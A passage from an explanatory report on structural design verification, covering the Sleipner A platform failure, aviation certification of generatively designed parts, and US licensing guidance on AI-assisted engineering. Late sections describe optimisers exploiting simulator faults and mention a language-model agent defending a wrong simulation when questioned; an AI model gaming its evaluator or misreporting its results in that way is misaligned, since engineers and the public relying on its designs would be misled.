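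Shear rises from zero in the middle of the wall to its maximum at the ends, and a few distorted elements capture this rise poorly. The program also computes stresses at points inside the elements rather than at the ends of the wall. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) reports that a similarly distorted mesh gave a shear force that was 48% wrong at the point where the program computed it, and 62% wrong if used as the value at the end of the wall. NAFEMS used simpler elements than the original team, so these percentages illustrate how the error arose but don't reproduce its original size.

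A finer mesh would have exposed the problem, because the computed shear would have changed as the elements shrank. But it would not necessarily have given the right answer, because the computed stress at a perfectly sharp corner keeps growing as the mesh gets finer. Even on NAFEMS's finest mesh, shear values derived from the stresses varied by about 20% of the true value, depending on which side of the section the engineer took them from. Adding up the forces at the corners of the elements gave the exact shear on every mesh.

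### Missing steel and the ballast test

Concrete walls resist shear much better with stirrups, steel bars that run through the thickness of the wall. The lower part of the tricell walls had stirrups, but they stopped just below the place that failed, because the calculations indicated that none were needed there. A steel bar about a metre long crossed each tricell corner, but it was too short to add much strength without stirrups.

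The engineers had also overestimated the wall's strength. They used a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code that overstated how much the compression along the wall added to its strength.

| | Depth of water above the wall (metres) |
|---|---|
| Load the wall had to carry safely | 70 |
| The same load with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 |
| Failure predicted by the 1977 code | 120 |
| Failure predicted after the accident | 62 |
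| Actual failure (estimated) | 65 |

*Figures from Collins and colleagues.*

If the code's figure of 120 metres was calculated with the correct shear force, as seems likely, the wall would have passed the code even with a perfect mesh. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

On 23 August, the builders lowered the base into the Gandsfjord, near Stavanger, in a controlled ballast test. About 5 metres short of the planned depth, a tricell wall broke. Water poured into one shaft at almost 1,000 tonnes a minute, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), and the pumps could not keep up. On the earlier Gullfaks platforms, the builders could control the water in the tricells through pipes. Sleipner A's tricells each had a 50-centimetre hole instead,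 so the sea kept flowing in. The base sank in about 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. All 22 people on board escaped. The structure had cost about US$180 million, and the total loss was about US$700 million.

Collins and Vecchio made the 62-metre prediction after the accident, for the engineering firm that had designed the reinforcement, so its close match with the actual failure is weaker evidence than a blind prediction's match would be. However, Norwegian Contractors commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause.

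### Why the checks missed it

The design software identified critical locations, which engineers could then check by hand. It did not identify the ends of the tricell walls because it understated the load on them and overstated their strength. The manual checks therefore relied on the software's results, which they were supposed to test.

Statoil hired an outside company, Veritec, to verify the design, but limited the work to documents that Statoil selected. Veritec still warned that long, narrow elements could make the analysis inaccurate. The design team gave the question to two consultants who were already working on the project. The consultants proposed corrections to elements elsewhere, but the team left the tricells unchanged. A software handbook accepted skew angles up to 45°, and an earlier platform had used similar elements in the domes of its cells. Neither fact addressed Veritec's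 concern about the elements' length relative to their width.

Engineers at the reinforcement firm recalled a proposal to put a minimum amount of steel at every level, regardless of the analysis. The project rejected it, which Wackers attributes to cost, weight and confidence in the software. Collins and colleagues calculate that continuing the stirrups up the wall would have let it withstand about 20 metres more water. The wall would probably have survived the test, though without the intended safety factor.

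Wackers argues that nobody made an error, because each decision was reasonable by the standards of the time and the flaw became obvious only afterwards. A professor he interviewed disagreed, saying that any second-year student with a slide rule would have noticed the flaw. The calculation is easy, but nothing in the software's output prompted anyone to do it for this wall. If a rule had required a hand estimate at every main joint, engineers would have done it anyway.

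The engineers designed the replacement by returning to the hand calculation methods used for the first platforms, because finding every flaw in the computer routines would have taken too long. They had designed the whole structure and built most of it before the new computer results arrived. The deck was installed on the new base on 29 April 1993.

### Who checks the calculations

Independent checking means someone outside the design team, as well as the engineer who signs or seals the design, determines whether it is safe. The UK government introduced it for nearly all road structures after bridge failures in the 1970s, according to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*.

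*Technical approval of highway structures*, part of the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, requires more independent checking for more difficult structures. A second engineer in the same team may check a simple structure. A more complicated one needs a separate team, which may belong to the same firm, and the most complex or unconventional structures need a team from another organisation. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges (2002) also lists a 1974 standard on independent checks of temporary works and construction methods for major structures. Such checks matter because a structure can face its worst load before it is finished, as Sleipner A did.

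In Germany, specially recognised checking engineers review structural calculations. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the building authority can assign them to check a structure's stability calculations, as FIM-Portal's *Test engineers for structural analysis Recognition* (2021) explains. In Bavaria, they certify that the calculations are complete and correct, and also monitor construction, according to BayernPortal. Veritec, by contrast, had no such duty to cover the whole design. Berlin requires checking engineers to have at least ten years' professional experience, including five on stability calculations for unusually difficult structures, according to Service-Portal Berlin.

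Independent checking costs more than internal control, and *Qualifications and Internal Checks versus Independent Proof of Structural Design* (2017) describes an intense European debate about whether internal checks could replace it. The Sleipner A accident illustrates the risk of relying on a contractor's own quality system, but one accident can't show how often independent checkers catch errors that internal checks miss.

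In a peer review of an unusual structure, outside specialists examine the concept, the loads and the ways the structure might fail, which engineers may take for granted in a routine check against a design code. Shell did something similar after the accident, when it learned that the base of its Draugen platform, which Norwegian Contractors was also building, contained the same error. It stopped work and ordered analyses from its own staff and outside experts. After about three months, their results agreed with the builder's model tests, and work resumed.

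### Separate people, models and assumptions

A checker needs to be independent enough of the project to insist on an expensive change. The consultants who reviewed Sleipner A's skewed elements worked for the design team, which was already behind schedule.

The checker also needs to build a separate model from the drawings, because copying the input file would copy its mistakes, including a poor mesh. Separate assumptions are harder to achieve, since two firms using different programs could both have applied the 1977 code and accepted the same weak wall. Exposing that error required a better theory of shear or a physical test.

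Running the same software again is a weak check, even if another company does it. Suppose the designer and the checker each miss one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one error in a hundred gets past both, but if the misses come from a fault in a program they share, one in ten gets past both.

This happened with the hull of a production ship for the Johan Castberg oil field. The program Stofat underestimated fatigue damage under certain conditions, and the verifier, DNV GL, had used the same program as the designer. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Investigation of the reasons for the challenges faced in constructing hull* (2021) concludes that this "weakens the barrier verification is meant to provide". Equinor, formerly Statoil, also had to review other floating installations to find which analyses had used a faulty version (Equinor, 2020).

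In May 2017, Equinor compared simplified and detailed fatigue results and found an unexpectedly large difference, which was an early sign of the fault. The firm then responsible for the design rechecked its work, found no errors and suggested that its assumptions might explain part of the difference. Nobody investigated further, and DNV GL did not confirm the fault until April 2020. An independent calculation is therefore of little use unless the project team decides beforehand how large a disagreement must be to stop work.

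### If an optimiser had designed the base

The Sleipner engineers relied on an incorrect shear value by accident, whereas an optimiser told to minimise concrete and steel would remove material wherever the computed shear was too low. If the program calculates only 53% of the true shear, a wall with a calculated safety factor of exactly 1.5 has a real factor of 0.53 × 1.5 ≈ 0.8 and fails under its ordinary load. Statoil's investigators found no other comparably serious weakness in the base, but an optimiser could have introduced many.

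The contrast is only partial, because the engineers were also optimising. After they filled the tricell corners, their calculations showed that the walls were acceptable. Part of the improvement was real because the walls were shorter, but the coarser mesh may also have understated the shear further. An optimiser that changes a shape and its mesh together could exploit the same effect thousands of times.

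Ivar Holand (1997), in *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, recommends that commercial software warn automatically about the risk of errors. This would be especially useful in a design search, where nobody looks at every mesh. The limits would have to be strict enough, however, because a warning set at the handbook's 45° would not have flagged Sleipner A's elements.

Defenders of automated design can reply that optimised designs also get more analysis, sometimes including a fuller simulation like the one in the stent study. A fuller simulation is a safeguard if its assumptions differ from the original simulation's, but running many simulations is not enough by itself. Sleipner A's software checked several thousand locations under several hundred load cases, perhaps a million combinations, but all the forces came from the same global analysis.

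Hand checks are harder on the irregular shapes that optimisers produce, where there may be no straight wall to treat as a beam. An engineer can still imagine a cut through the part and check that the computed forces across it balance the loads on either side. A search can't easily exploit this check, because the loads alone determine the total force across the cut, whatever the mesh. The check doesn't test the strength of the material, so it would not have exposed the error in the 1977 code.

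## Certifying generatively designed aircraft and spacecraft parts

Two independent calculations can share the same false assumption. Aviation rules reduce this risk by requiring manufacturers to prove an aircraft structure's strength with physical tests, unless experience with similar structures has established that their calculation method works.

### Proof of structure

In the United States, section 25.307 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to show that the structure is strong enough under every critical loading condition. They may use structural analysis only for structures like those "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable", according to the wording reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 25.307* in February 2026. Otherwise, they must test the structure. eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards*, the US government's online edition,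 still listed the section in July 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the same wording in its rule, CS 25.307. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) amended its paragraph to match. According to the FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*, the change also clarified how heavily a manufacturer must load the structure when a test is necessary.

EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* defines two levels of load. Limit load is the highest expected in service, and ultimate load is normally 1.5 times that. A bracket that carries at most 10 kilonewtons in service must hold 10 kilonewtons without harmful permanent deformation and 15 kilonewtons for at least three seconds without failing.

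The rules also list many of the loads, including gusts, landings, towing and emergency landings. This guards against some underspecified objectives, because the manufacturer has to prove strength in an emergency landing even if the engineer left that case out of the search. Someone still has to work out which loads are critical for each part, usually by calculation. If that calculation misses the worst case, as the Sleipner A software did, the test may apply the wrong load.

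### When a generated shape counts as new

Neither rule refers to the designer, so a branching bracket needs the same evidence whether a person or a program designed it. The amount of evidence depends on how closely the bracket resembles structures that the manufacturer has already tested. EASA's guidance distinguishes three classes.

| Class | Compared with tested designs | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
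| New | Significantly different geometry, load paths or materials | Analysis and new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Comparable design concepts | Analysis, earlier tests and some additional tests |
| Derivative | Nearly identical design concepts | Analysis and earlier tests |

*Summarised from EASA's guidance. A manufacturer may also rely on tests alone.*

The manufacturer must justify any class other than "new", so an unfamiliar generated shape starts in "new", the most demanding class. Under the guidance, finite element analysis of complex structures is reliable only when full-scale tests have validated it.

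A manufacturer could object that an odd-looking part may carry its loads in a simple way. The guidance partly supports this argument by allowing standard formulas where load paths are clear. But an optimised part has less spare material to make up for errors in the simulation, so tests of other generated parts, made in the same way from the same metal, would be better evidence than tests of conventional parts.

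EASA says the original tests of a part may still be sufficient if the aircraft becomes heavier and engineers thicken the part without changing its general layout. A generative program rerun with the higher load may produce a different layout, because topology optimisation can be very sensitive to small changes in its settings. The manufacturer might then have to test the part again.

A neural network that helps to fly an aircraft keeps producing outputs in flight, so regulators have to consider how it will behave in untested conditions. By contrast, an AI design program finishes its work before the part flies, and engineers can measure the part. However, EASA material for IFASD (2026), a forum on aeroelasticity and structural dynamics, recommends considering the accuracy of the analysis and the similarity to tested structures. Both considerations apply to AI-generated shapes.

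### From material samples to the full structure

Engineers usually arrange the tests as a pyramid, with many small tests at the bottom and a few large ones at the top.

1. They break small samples, called coupons, to measure the material's strength.
2. They test details such as joints and the edges of access holes.
3. They test sub-components, such as a wing panel or a section of a spar (the main beam of a wing).
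4. They load a complete component, such as a wing or tail fin.
5. They load a full-scale structure, which may be a nearly complete airframe.

The lower levels supply strength values for the calculations, and the upper levels check whether the calculations predict how load spreads through the assembled structure. EASA asks manufacturers to explain any disagreement between test and analysis, even if the part didn't fail early.

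Engineers test many coupons because material strength varies. Where one member's failure would be critical, aviation rules require a design strength that 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. If an engineer uses the weakest of n samples to set this value, and assumes nothing about how strength varies, the value will be too high whenever all the samples come from the strongest 99% of the material. The chance of that is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Assuming a particular statistical distribution can reduce the number of samples needed.

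A manufacturer can use these results for every part it makes from the same material by the same process. Conventional designs also share details, such as a standard bolted joint, so one set of tests can cover many parts. A generated part may contain branches and junctions found in no other part, so fewer earlier test results apply to it.

If a manufacturer relies on tests alone, one strong specimen could pass by luck. For metal parts that carry flight loads along a single path, EASA therefore suggests multiplying the test loads by 1.15. The bracket above would have to hold 17.25 kilonewtons instead of 15.

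### Printed metal

Many generated shapes are easiest to make by 3D printing, which melts metal powder layer by layer. The process can leave pores inside the part and a rough surface, and fatigue cracks tend to start at both. For a crack of depth a under a repeated stress range Δσ, the quantity that drives its growth is

ΔK = YΔσ√(πa),

where Y depends on the shape of the crack and the part. In many metals, the growth per load cycle is roughly proportional to the cube of ΔK. A defect four times as deep doubles ΔK, so the crack initially grows about eight times as fast. A three-second strength test on a new part may not reveal this.

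Fatigue therefore needs separate evidence. EASA's *CS 25.571 Damage tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* requires analysis supported by tests when a manufacturer shows that a part will last for a fixed service life. The US rule for large helicopters, eCFR's *§ 29.307 Proof of structure*, explicitly applies the condition about reliable analysis to fatigue calculations too.

The strength of printed metal also depends on how the part was printed. EASA's *CS 25.601 General* notes that with printing and casting, a material's properties are set only near the end of production. A thin strut may cool faster than a thick test coupon printed beside it and have a different strength. EASA advises manufacturers to discuss their evidence with the agency early and to plan a pyramid of tests and analysis like the one for composites. *AMC 20-29 Composite Aircraft Structure* asks for test evidence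 that the permitted variations in material and processing are acceptable.

McClelland, a NASA engineer, lists similar problems in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (2022). Two suppliers may print the same part from the same alloy and get different strengths. Workers remove the temporary supports by hand, which leaves an uneven surface. A NASA standard for printed parts, NASA-STD-6030, also requires additional testing and inspection. McClelland sees great promise in hollow, bone-like parts that no machine tool could cut, but these are hard to certify because tools can't reach the inside surfaces to smooth them.

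### The Airbus and Autodesk partition

In 2015, Airbus and the software company Autodesk unveiled a "bionic partition" for the A320, a wall between the cabin and the galley. It holds a folding seat for two flight attendants, attaches to the aircraft at only four points and has a large opening for stretchers. To pass certification, it must withstand a crash test at 16 times the force of gravity. If the seat and two attendants weigh 175 kilograms, they exert a force of about 27 kilonewtons in the test, equal to the weight of 2.8 tonnes.

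*Nature-Based Hybrid Computational Geometry System for Optimizing Component Structure* (Nagy, Zhao and Benjamin, 2018) describes the search, in which a program connected 48 points with straight members, imitating how slime mould links food sources. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted 50 inputs over 100 generations of 200 designs, or 20,000 in all. The search rejected any design that, in finite element analysis, moved at least 2 millimetres or reached at least 50% of the material's permitted stress.

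The designers noticed that the lightest frames could have large holes, which might cause trouble when passengers or objects bumped into the wall, so they added a second objective that penalised such holes. This was sensible, but the new objective measured the spread of material rather than the force the wall could resist.

The analysis was static, but a crash applies its load suddenly. A load applied all at once can deflect an elastic structure up to twice as far as the same load applied slowly, which would use up the margin left by a 50% stress limit. A crash load takes a short time to build up, so the real increase may be much smaller, but only a dynamic analysis or a test can show how large it is. The designers also divided the frame into printable pieces after the search, so the search had not scored the joints between them.

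Published figures for the weight saving vary. Nagy and colleagues report 50%, while Autodesk's *Reimagining the future of air travel* gives 45%, or about 30 kilograms per partition. Autodesk's page also states that four partitions would save up to 500 kilograms per aircraft, but at 30 kilograms each they would save about 120. Its estimate that each aircraft would emit 166 tonnes less carbon dioxide a year matches the 500-kilogram figure. Under the same fuel assumptions, saving 120 kilograms would cut emissions by about 40 tonnes a year.

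The schedule slipped repeatedly. Aero Mag's *Autodesk and Airbus pioneer 3D printed partition* reported that a first phase of testing was complete and a test flight would follow the next year. Sander (2016), in *The Future of ALM*, expected the partition to be ready for an Airbus test aircraft by about the end of 2016, and Autodesk suggested it could enter commercial service by 2018. Nagy, in *Bionic Partition*, describes a prototype undergoing the 16g crash tests. Four years after the unveiling, Airbus's Bastian Schaefer said the partition had been "tested successfully" but was "not flying yet", according to Eureka's *Airbus has moved from generatively designing components to the factories*. None of these accounts gives a measured load or deflection.

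By then Airbus had changed the manufacturing method. Autodesk says the change was due to manufacturing and material requirements, and that Airbus would use a 3D-printed plastic mould to cast a second version in an alloy already qualified for flight. This would let Airbus reuse existing material tests, but it would still need to check the process, because EASA's warning about properties that are settled late also covers castings.

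There appears to be no public announcement that either version entered service, but a different product with the same name did. Gavine (2021), in *Airbus installs innovative Bionic Partitions in A320s*, reports that Airbus had begun installing a carbon-fibre panel made by Bucher, which had passed an approval programme that included the 16g requirement. Bucher says its method can reduce weight by more than 30%. The panel is a flat sandwich with a honeycomb core and fibres aligned to suit the loads, so it is closer to familiar aircraft structures than a printed lattice is.

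Smaller printed parts reached aircraft sooner. Sander records the first flight of a printed titanium cabin bracket in June 2014.

### NASA's evolved structures

NASA applies its own standards to spacecraft. At its Goddard Space Flight Center, McClelland developed a process called "evolved structures". An engineer enters the loads, mounting points and keep-out areas into Autodesk's commercial software, which uses topology optimisation to generate a part. A workshop then mills or prints it.

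His main example is a bracket for EXCITE, a telescope carried by a balloon. The bracket holds a 1.35-kilogram mirror assembly and had a target mass of 0.2 kilograms. It had to survive 10g vertically and 3g sideways when the parachute opened, and its lowest natural frequency had to exceed 100 hertz to avoid vibration from a cooler.

| | Best manufacturable human design | Generated, milled | Generated, printed |
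|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency per kilogram (Hz/kg) | 240 | 740 | 885 |
| Predicted peak stress | 1 | about 1/7 | about 1/9 |

*Stress relative to the human design. Figures from McClelland (2022).*

The comparison covers one bracket and one pair of human engineers. It excludes their fourth design, which met the requirements but was hard to make. The presenter of the method says in NASA slides that he also did the stress analysis for the human designs, so the comparison was not blind.

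The two engineers took two days, while the generated versions took about 30 minutes of an engineer's time and an hour of computing. But McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* requires a separate, detailed finite element analysis before anyone makes a part, because the optimiser's coarse model misses local stress peaks near the mounting points. With this step, a simple part takes at least a day. The advantage over the two engineers is still large, but smaller than it is without the analysis.

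The detailed analysis calculates a margin of safety,

M = S / (Fσ) − 1,

where S is the strength of the material, σ the computed stress and F a safety factor, generally 1.25 against permanent bending and 1.4 against breaking. Suppose the metal yields at 240 megapascals and the coarse model gives a stress of 160. The margin is 0.20, which is acceptable. If a finer model finds a peak of 200 megapascals, the margin falls to −0.04 and the part fails the check.

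The guide also warns that if one mounting point carries less than a tenth of the load on another, the software sometimes leaves the lightly loaded one disconnected from the rest of the part, a fault like the floating solar panels. In Popular Science's *NASA is using AI to help design lighter parts*, McClelland says that the algorithm can make structures too thin and that its results "need a human eye".

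NASA had four versions of the bracket made and ran vibration tests on three of them. In those three, the lowest natural frequency was within 3% of the prediction. Strength was much harder to predict. The brackets generally failed at more than three times the predicted load, probably because the calculation used the highest stress at a single point. This error is on the safe side, but EASA's guidance would still require a manufacturer to explain it.

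The simulation also predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the milled one, but the milled one was significantly stronger in the test. McClelland suggests that the strength values for the printed alloys, which came from suppliers' data sheets, were less accurate. A search that chose the material by predicted strength would have picked a weaker bracket. His guide requires strength values for printed metal in flight parts to come from tests.

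The bracket didn't need much strength. At 10g, the mirror assembly exerts only about 130 newtons, the weight of 13.5 kilograms on Earth. The bracket had to be stiff to meet the vibration requirement, and a part that is stiff enough is often stronger than it needs to be. McClelland concludes that evolved structures add no risk to aerospace projects. The vibration tests support this for stiffness, but the published tests don't measure fatigue life. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) reports plans to use the process on the planetary missions Dragonfly and Mars Sample Return.

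### The cost of testing

The partition search simulated 20,000 designs, but the developers describe only one full-scale printed prototype. Building and crash-testing even a hundred designs would have been impractical. Testing the top-ranked design can show that it fails, but not whether a design the simulator ranked 500th would have performed better. Each failure also adds delay, because the next top-ranked design needs its own specimen and test.

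Small parts make it easier to build and compare several versions. NASA discovered that the predicted ranking of its brackets was wrong by building both milled and printed versions, instead of only the predicted best. Rocket engines can also go from drawing to test quickly. LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, generates engines with software called Noyron. The test-site operator, AEL, confirms one long firing at a thrust of 5 kilonewtons in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024). 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports later firings of two larger engines, less than three weeks after the company set their specifications. The schedule and thrust for these later tests are the company's claims, and one successful firing wouldn't establish how long an engine lasts. In March 2026, Aspire Space (2026) announced that LEAP 71's much larger 200-kilonewton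 engine had been built, with firing tests planned for later in the year.

For large parts, a manufacturer could reduce the cost by restricting the search to variations on a tested design. It might fix the alloy, joints, minimum thickness and general layout, and let the software change only the dimensions. The results would then be more likely to count as "similar new" or "derivative" structures, which need fewer tests. But such a search can't find the unfamiliar layouts that might save the most weight.

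## The engineer's seal on AI-assisted designs

An aircraft manufacturer has to prove a part's strength to a regulator, but for most bridges, large buildings and water systems in the United States, a licensed engineer vouches for the design by putting a personal seal on the drawings. Licensing boards and professional societies have begun to set out what that engineer must do when software produces part of the design.

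### Licences, seals and exemptions

Each US state has a board that licenses engineers and can discipline them. The American Society of Plumbing Engineers (ASPE) lists the minimum requirements for a licence: an accredited degree or its equivalent, two examinations and four years of practical work under an experienced licensed engineer. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) develops the examinations and publishes a model law, which states can copy or change.

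The seal is a stamp or digital mark with the engineer's name and licence number. An engineer who seals a drawing accepts professional responsibility for it. Building authorities generally want a seal before they approve plans for a large structure. Engineers may seal only work over which they had responsible charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) quotes the model law, which defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work".

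Many engineers never need a seal. According to NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions*, 53 US states and territories exempt some engineering work from licensing. The best-known exemption, the industrial exemption, typically covers a manufacturer's employees who work on the company's own products. An engineer can therefore usually optimise a car body or an aircraft bracket for an employer without a licence.

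NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* asks states to abolish these exemptions wherever the work could affect public safety. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would benefit from the change, and it concedes that a licence doesn't guarantee safety. Manufacturers can reply that aircraft and stents already have to pass a regulator's tests. That is a good reply for those products, but many others are sold without such approval.

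NSPE also wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. For generative design, this could include the programmers who write the optimiser as well as the engineer who uses it.

### Case 24-2

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. The opinions are influential, but NSPE can't suspend an engineer's licence. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an experienced environmental engineer, "Engineer A", who had two jobs for "Client W", a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans and specifications for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site.

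The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A used AI software for both the report and the plans, including a drafting tool that was new to the market and unfamiliar to A. Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching online for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review and adjusted a few elements to suit the site. Client W then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

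| Question | The board's answer |
|---|---|
| Was it ethical to write the report with AI, given the thorough check? | Partly. The check was adequate, but Engineer A shared the client's information without permission and left out technical citations. |
| Was it ethical to draft the plans with AI, given the high-level review? | Using the tool was acceptable. Failing to maintain responsible charge was unethical. |
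| Did Engineer A have to tell the client about the AI? | No, unless the contract required it, but engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. |

The board accepted the drafting tool because it had accepted earlier ones. In Case 90-6, it found that engineers could seal documents made with computer-assisted drafting and design if they had prepared the documents themselves or had directed and controlled the people who did. In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as making the design of any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse, then offered to design facilities despite having no experience in doing so. The board found this unethical because the engineer lacked competence, but it stressed that it was not rejecting computers. Engineer A, by contrast, was competent in the field.

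The board found Engineer A's review of the plans inadequate because it holds that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's. It compares using AI to giving a problem to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them. Engineer A did not do this. In its account of the facts, the board mentions a seal only on the draft report, but in its conclusion it treats the plans as sealed too.

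A more careful reading of the plans would probably have caught both faults. Engineer A could have compared dimensions between drawings and checked the safety features against the local rules. A simulator exploit is harder to find this way, because drawings can be complete and consistent even if the stress calculation behind them is wrong.

On confidentiality, the board reasoned that uploading the client's information to an open-source interface amounted to making it public. That depends on how the tool worked, because open-source software can run on an engineer's own computer without anyone else seeing the information.

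The board's reasoning on disclosure is inconsistent. It argues in its discussion that AI fundamentally shaped both documents, and that this warranted disclosure under the code's duty to give credit for engineering work. Yet it concludes that engineers have no ethical obligation to disclose AI use, as with other design software. The conclusion is easier to apply, since engineers don't normally list the programs they use. But disclosure would be especially useful for an optimised design, because a client who knows that the shape came from a search can ask for a second simulation by a different method.

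### Responsible charge over a search

NSPE's definition of responsible charge is more detailed than the model law's. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* (2017) requires the engineer to be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions or direct and control the people who make them. An engineer who reviews finished drawings without having been involved in the design does not meet the definition. NSPE issued the position statement in January 2017 and revised it in 2019, so it predates current AI design tools.

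No engineer can take part in every choice in a design search. The search for the Airbus partition covered 20,000 designs. Looking at each one for a minute would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

This doesn't necessarily prevent responsible charge. Human designers also discard many ideas that nobody reviews, and the engineer seals only the final design. Most of the important engineering decisions in a search come before the first candidate or after the last:

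- which loads and conditions the design must withstand
- what the score rewards and which limits are absolute
- which simulator to use, and for what range of designs it is reliable
- which design to choose and how to test it.

An engineer who makes these decisions and understands their effects can plausibly claim to have been engaged throughout. If a software vendor makes them and supplies the selected shape, an engineer who then checks the drawings has not met NSPE's definition, even if the check is careful.

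A simulator exploit is a difficult case for this interpretation. In the solar panel study, the search stacked panels almost on top of one another because the ray tracer missed the shadows between them. Nobody decided that stacked panels should count as unshaded. An engineer could make every decision on the list in good faith and still get a shape that owes its score to a fault in the simulator, so real control has to include looking for such faults. The stent researchers did some of this by setting their limits before the search and running one of the agent's designs through a fuller model that the agent had never seen.

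When several engineers share a project, there can also be work that none of them takes responsibility for. An article from the State of Minnesota describes a precast concrete structure designed without AI. The engineer of record took responsibility only up to the tops of the footings and piers, and the precast manufacturer's engineer took responsibility for the components but not for the whole system. A review found that no licensed engineer was in responsible charge of the overall structure, and the parties quickly corrected this. The same could happen if one engineer specifies the loads, another runs the optimiser and a third seals the drawings, and each assumes that someone else has validated the simulator.

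Licensing rules have traditionally covered the supervision of people. *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (Tripp, 2024) explains that until May 2024, engineers in North Carolina could exercise responsible charge only over their own employees. Employment is a poor guide to how much control an engineer has over software. An engineer who writes the scoring function for a bought program may control its results closely, while another may know very little about a program that a colleague wrote.

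### A tool like CAD, or something more?

The board in Case 24-2 asks whether AI is a new tool or "something more", but it never answers directly. *Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026), from the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, draws on interviews with 21 people, including leaders of engineering firms, public clients, insurers and licensing officials. Several saw AI as no different from the software that engineers already use for structural analysis or traffic forecasting. Engineers have always had to check the results of such software and take responsibility for them. One public client cared only "whether the answer is right", not whether engineers used AI.

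This view is practical because an engineer can't blame the software and licensing boards don't have to write new rules for every new program.

The objection is that a generative program chooses the beam, whereas a drafting program draws the beam an engineer has chosen. The ethics board recognised part of this distinction in Case 90-6. It regarded computer-aided design (CAD) as merely a better way to draw, but warned that computer-assisted drafting and design could become a crutch or a substitute for judgement. The ACEC Research Institute writes that earlier software improved how engineers did specific tasks, while AI can influence how whole organisations make decisions, and that generative AI is probabilistic, unlike conventional engineering software.

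However, randomness is not the main problem, because deterministic software can also be wrong. The Sleipner A software would have computed the same wrong shear force every time. Topology optimisation is also normally deterministic, and it produced checkerboard patterns for years because the simulator overestimated their stiffness.

Defenders of the tool view can also argue that senior engineers have always left design choices to junior staff, and that responsible charge exists to govern this. The intern comparison in Case 24-2 fits that argument. But an intern doesn't usually try thousands of shapes in the analysis program and submit the one with the best result. An intern who did would need the same extra checking as an optimiser. A supervisor can ask either an intern or a language-model agent for reasons, but the agent may defend a wrong simulation, as *False Summit and Silent Drift* found.

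The tool view is right about who should answer for the design, but it understates how much checking a search requires. Unlike an engineer who draws one beam and then analyses it, an engineer who analyses the winner of a search has particular reason to expect the error in the analysis to make the design look better than it is.

Both views also depend on engineers who can recognise a bad result. The ACEC Research Institute reports concern that engineers may lose this ability. Young engineers have traditionally developed judgement by doing repetitive calculations and checking drawings, and AI now does some of this work. One public client considered the loss of expertise a greater long-term risk than inaccurate AI. The institute chose its interviewees for their experience, so the interviews show how informed people think about the problem but not how common each opinion is.

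### Which guidance binds engineers

In 2025, NCEES adopted position statement 6.10 on AI, under which licensed engineers keep ultimate responsibility for decisions and must not use AI to practise outside their competence. Before using AI outputs, they must critically assess them and perform "independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability". They should document the methods, data sources and assumptions so that others can verify the results.

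The statement does not bind engineers directly. NCEES asks its member boards to develop their own guidelines or rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the text to its licensees on 23 January 2026 with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*. The board had noticed a national increase in the use of AI for plans and technical analyses. It wrote that the statement was worth considering but that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

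NCEES doesn't define "independent". The licensed engineer performs the checks, so the statement doesn't require an outside checker. British and German rules do require one for some structures. The statement also doesn't specify whether the engineer may reuse the same simulator.

Texas took a different approach. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) describes AI as a tool that state law does not ban. According to the board, engineers should check that AI outputs are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles. They should also protect client data and avoid projects outside their established competence. The board decided that existing law and rules already covered these points and declined to develop a further opinion. Those rules bind every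 licensee, whatever the status of the board's letter.

The Texas board defines AI software as software that uses machine learning, which would exclude ordinary topology optimisation. This makes little practical difference, because the board asks for the same oversight of AI as of any other software. But the definition could matter in states with special AI guidance, because an optimiser without machine learning can exploit a simulator as well as one with it.

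North Carolina's guidance is the most demanding of the three. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) requires engineers to keep direct control of the work, supervise the data that goes into the AI and be able to reproduce its output without AI. They should also keep detailed records, including calculations, inputs, outputs and validation procedures.

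The guidelines rest on a binding state rule, which forbids engineers from sealing work unless they were in responsible charge of it. The parts of the rule that the board quotes don't mention reproducing an output without AI. An engineer facing discipline could therefore argue that this requirement is only the board's interpretation, although the guidelines use the word "shall".

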